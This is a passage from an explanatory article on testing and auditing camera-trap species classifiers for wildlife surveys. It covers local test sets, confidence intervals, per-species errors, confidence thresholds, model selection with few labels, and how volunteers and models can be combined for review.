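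Which way a model confuses two species can matter as much as how often it does so. Fergus suggests that a classifier could control a feeder that offers contraceptive bait to grey squirrels only. If it labelled a red squirrel grey, a protected animal would get the bait, while a grey squirrel labelled red would only go without it.

### The cost of leaving images unread

Testing a model takes time, but so does reviewing images without one. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized British survey produces tens of thousands of images a month. Conservation AI, a free platform that closed as a public service in 2025, processed about four million a week at its peak. If nobody has time to look at the images, a decline they record can go unnoticed.

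In *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) timed two people and Conservation AI's UK Mammals model on the same images. The people took 3.2 seconds per image and the model took 0.16. At those rates, all 850,870 images from a Chester Zoo survey would take 94.5 eight-hour working days by hand or 1.6 days of continuous computing. The real difference is probably larger, because the human rate comes from about ten minutes of work and few people could keep it up for months.

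People also miss animals. DeepFaune-UK reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 MammalWeb images that people had checked by hand and marked empty. Fergus rechecked a random 48 of the 848 and found an animal in at least five. If those 48 are typical, about 90 of the model's apparent errors were human errors. A project should therefore compare a model with what it would have without the model, which may be slower labels with some mistakes, or no labels at all.

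### A test on the programme's own cameras

The most important safeguard is a test on local images. An expert labels a random sample of images from the project's cameras, including images the model classified as empty, without seeing the model's output. If the project also trains the model on its own images, it should split them by site, so that each camera's images are used either for training or for testing. A random split would put images of the same stump, and often of the same animal a second later, in both sets.

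DeepFaune-UK had a macro F1 of 0.991 on images that Fergus had held back from his own archive. He had kept near-identical images together when splitting the archive, but 16% to 18% of the held-back images still shared a camera view with a training image. On MammalWeb's images the score was 0.850, even when naming the right group counted as correct. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the archive test used cropped animals while the MammalWeb test also included the detector's mistakes. Schneider and others, whom Fergus cites, made a more direct comparison. Their best model was 95.6% accurate at its training locations in Canadian parks and 68.7% at new ones.

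Even other people's images may overlap with the training data. Fergus found that 1,039 of his original 21,640 test images were exact copies of images in his archive, and he removed every burst that contained one. His check couldn't find copies that someone had resized or saved again. A project testing a published model should therefore use images it has never shared.

### How much a small test can show

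Suppose a model labels 270 of 300 local images correctly. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but another 300 images would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of images. Here it is 3.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 86.6% and 93.4%.

If only 20 of the images show a badger and the model gets 18 right, the accuracy is again 90%, but the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 70% to 97%. The project can't tell from this test whether the model misses one badger in thirty or nearly one in three.

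Both calculations assume that the images are independent, which images from one camera are not. With $m$ images from each camera, $n$ images are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same camera. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 300 images from ten cameras are worth about 77, and the margin grows from 3.4 to 6.7 points. The same number from 100 cameras is worth 250, and the margin is 3.7. Labelling a few images from many cameras is therefore much better than labelling many from a few.

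Resampling avoids having to guess the correlation. A program draws whole cameras at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the accuracy. After thousands of rounds, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For 1,850 of the MammalWeb images, DeepFaune-UK's accuracy was 90.5%. Resampling by burst gave a range of 88.7% to 92.2%, while resampling by contributor, a rough proxy for site, gave 86.8% to 93.2%. Fergus also resampled whole camera sites in most of his African test.

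### Results for each species

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall but worse on a species that matters to the programme. A newer version of DeepFaune-UK raised accuracy on the MammalWeb images from 88.8% to 90.6%. But it labelled 242 images as muntjac, an invasive deer, compared with 91 for the older version. None of the 242 showed a muntjac, and most showed roe deer. Every muntjac record on a map based on these labels would be false. The label may be more reliable where muntjac are common, because precision rises with prevalence.

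A test needs enough images of a species to give a reliable result for it. Hitchcock and colleagues tested the UK Mammals model on 177 records of hedgehogs, 49 of foxes and 8 of badgers, before and after training it further with 2,341 images. When they accepted labels above 65% confidence, recall for badgers rose from 75% to 88%. The model found seven of the eight badgers instead of six, and the 95% confidence interval for seven out of eight is about 53% to 98%. The improvement for badgers is therefore in doubt, although Hitchcock and colleagues write that the small sample probably had little effect on their results.

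The hedgehog result is more reliable. Recall rose from 20% to 44%, so the model still missed more than half of the hedgehogs. Precision was 100% for hedgehogs and foxes, but all 234 records were of the three species, so the test apparently included no empty lawns or cats that the model could mistake for a hedgehog. The test therefore can't show how many false reports there would be in the full survey.

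A project can get enough images of rare species by adding every known image of them to the test set. Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024) did this with images from Serengeti National Park in Tanzania in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*. Their classifier had an error rate of 10.6% on an ordinary test set and 34.9% on the set with extra rare species. The higher rate reflects the deliberately difficult mix of images, so a project that uses this method should report results for each species separately and estimate overall accuracy from a random sample.

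### Choosing a model with few labels

A project often has several published models to choose from and little time to label images. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing which images a person should label. CODA runs all the models on the unlabelled images and uses their combined answers as a first guess at the correct labels. From these it estimates how often each model confuses each pair of classes. It then picks the image whose true label would most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that image, and CODA updates its estimates.

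Kay and colleagues tried CODA on 26 tasks with images or text. In over half of the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels, and in over 80% it did so using fewer than 100. On camera-trap images from WILDS, the model it picked was on average 2.0 points less accurate than the best one over the first 100 labels, compared with 2.9 when people labelled randomly chosen images. On the satellite land-use task, the figures were 0.7 and 1.9.

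CODA is designed to find the model with the highest overall accuracy, which may be poor at identifying rare species. It did badly on two text tasks in which one class was much more common than the other, and in one of them it chose a model that gave every text the same label. The images it selects are also a poor basis for estimating accuracy, because it selects them to distinguish between the models. A project still needs a random test set to estimate the accuracy of the model it chooses.

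If none of the models is good enough, the project can train one further. Fergus found that DeepFaune-UK was about as accurate on MammalWeb with about 150 training images per class as with ten times as many. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for choosing which images to label, explains that projects often start with images that cover the variety in their collection. Choosing the images with the model's least certain predictions becomes reliable only later.

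### Setting the confidence threshold

The right threshold for sending images to people depends on local results. In an invented example, a project has 100,000 images and estimates the following figures from a random local test. Reviewers take 3.2 seconds per image and correct every error they see.

| Labels accepted | Images to review | Review time | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | None | 12,000 |
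| Above 70% confidence | 15,000 | 13 hours | 6,000 |
| Above 90% confidence | 30,000 | 27 hours | 3,000 |
| Above 99% confidence | 50,000 | 44 hours | 1,500 |

The first 13 hours of review remove 6,000 errors, while going from 90% to 99% takes about 18 more hours and removes only 1,500. Whether 3,000 wrong labels are acceptable depends on the species involved. They would hardly matter if spread among common deer, but a few hundred false lynx records could ruin an occupancy estimate.

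Huebner and colleagues report results for a 95% confidence threshold on 36,469 test captures (bursts of up to three images). Of these captures, 69.5% had a label that met the threshold, and 97.2% of those labels were correct. About 700 wrong labels passed, while the other 30% of captures contained about four fifths of all the errors. The test captures came from a random split, so most of them probably came from cameras that had also supplied training images. More errors would probably pass at a new site, because accuracy there often falls more than confidence does.

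A threshold chosen on one set of images may not help on another. Fergus used his own archive to choose thresholds for DeepFaune-UK, then applied them to MammalWeb. Overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 88.9%, but average recall across species fell from 86.6% to 81.3%. None of the archive images he used were empty, while about 14% of the MammalWeb images were.

A stricter threshold isn't always safer either. In the test by Hitchcock and colleagues, raising the threshold from 65% to 95% reduced recall for hedgehogs from 44% to 30%. Precision for hedgehogs was already 100%, so it couldn't improve.

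### Which images people should review

If people review only the images with low confidence scores, the confident errors stay in the records. Some images therefore need review whatever their score, such as every report of a species that is rare, protected or new to the site. At 3.2 seconds each, someone could check all 242 "muntjac" labels in about 13 minutes and remove every false one. Real muntjac labelled as something else would still be missing from the muntjac records, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the remaining images.

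Hitchcock and colleagues propose a workflow in which MegaDetector first removes empty images, using a low threshold so that it discards few images of animals. The UK Mammals model then names the species, using a high threshold to avoid false reports. Finally, people review every image on which either model had low confidence and every image in which the species model found nothing. This last rule is important for hedgehogs because, even after further training, the species model found nothing in 60% of the hedgehog images at a threshold of 85%. The workflow still accepts wrong species labels that have high confidence. Hitchcock and colleagues measured the accuracy of the UK Mammals model but not of the whole workflow.

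Huebner and colleagues had volunteers look at confident labels too, but asked for fewer votes on them. For example, if the model labelled a capture "wildebeest" with 80% confidence, the label became final once the first five volunteers agreed. For most other species, captures could collect up to 15 votes. The researchers compared the results with expert labels for 5,314 captures, after leaving out empty captures and those the experts couldn't identify.

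| Animal | Error rate, model alone | Error rate, model and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 classes | 34.9% | 8.7% |
| Caracal | 82.8% | 3.5% |
| Leopard | 35.5% | 4.3% |
| Steenbok (a small antelope) | 100% | 48.6% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Aardwolf | 37.2% | 44.6% |

The model was a ResNet-18 from about 2018, so a current model might need less correction. Volunteers reduced errors in 42 of the 44 classes. They made more errors than they fixed for Thomson's gazelles, which look like two other local antelopes, and for aardwolves, which they often labelled "striped hyena". Huebner and colleagues suspect that volunteers were eager to see a hyena. An expert should therefore check species that people commonly confuse, even when many volunteers agree.

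Adding the model halved the time it took to classify the project's images. The study doesn't show that the model also made the volunteers more accurate, because it didn't include volunteers working alone. In earlier work on Serengeti images, volunteers were right 96.6% of the time without a model.

### When volunteers and a model agree

A project can also accept a label when a volunteer and a model agree on it. *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,849 bursts of images, mostly from cameras at schools. The anonymous volunteers were visitors to a Newcastle museum who labelled the images on touch screens. Their most common answer for each burst matched the experts' label 71% of the time. An earlier version of the UK Mammals model scored 78%, and the most common answer of MammalWeb's registered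 volunteers scored 97%.

| Who had to agree with the model | Bursts with agreement | Accuracy of the agreed label |
|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 3,676 (76%) | 96% |
| Most registered volunteers | 3,321 (68%) | 97% |
| Most museum visitors | 1,713 (35%) | 98% |

In the table, "most" means the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the volunteers gave it. The 98% applies to only about a third of the bursts, which were probably the easier ones. The rest still need a label from someone else. Registered volunteers were almost as accurate without the model.

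Agreement still makes the labels much more reliable, even though the visitors and the model were each often wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 55% of the bursts and both wrong on about 6%. If they gave the same wrong label in a fifth of the bursts they both got wrong, only about 1.3% of all bursts would have an agreed wrong label, and about 98% of the agreed labels would be correct.

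Relying on agreement between volunteers and models works less well when both make the same mistake. Volunteers often answer "nothing" when an animal is blurred or partly hidden, and models miss such animals too. "Nothing" was the only answer with precision below 95% under all three rules. A project that wants to find hedgehogs should be wary of discarding bursts because a volunteer and a model both found nothing.

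### Random audits over time

A test measures accuracy only for the months it covers, and accuracy at a camera can change with the seasons. It can also change when someone replaces a broken camera, because the new one may have a different flash or angle. Project staff can detect these changes by having an expert label a new random sample of images every month or season and comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy on earlier samples.

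A larger sample can reveal a smaller change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, an audit needs about 200 images in each period. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 680. These figures assume independent images, so audits should spread the images over many cameras. Reviewing 680 images at 3.2 seconds each takes about 36 minutes, although difficult species take longer.

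The model's confidence is a poor substitute for an audit. Jeon and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between BioCLIP 2's average confidence at a camera and its accuracy there, and many cameras didn't fit the pattern. They also tested whether confidence or changes in the images could show when a model needs further training. Both methods did about as well as guessing, while deciding correctly every time whether to train the model further would have improved the result by about 11 percentage points.

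Jeon and colleagues used images from eight cameras that had run for more than a year, stopped updating the model at different points, and tested it on later images. Models updated through the first quarter of the record averaged 73.1%, and those updated through three quarters averaged 82.7%. The models with more updates were also tested on fewer and different months, so part of the gain may have come from easier images.

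If accuracy falls, running the current software on an old labelled test set helps to show whether the images or the software changed. If the score on the old set has also fallen, the likely cause is a software update or a changed setting. If the score is the same, the new images are probably harder, and the results for each camera may show which cameras they come from.

Audits also depend on people who can identify the animals. In The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* (2026), South African researchers warn that automated identification could add to the loss of this skill, a loss that is already more severe in poorer countries with many species.

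A random audit can easily miss a problem at one camera or with one rare species. If 200 images come from 50 cameras, each camera contributes only about four. A project should therefore check extra images from every newly installed camera and keep reviewing all reports of the rare species it cares about.
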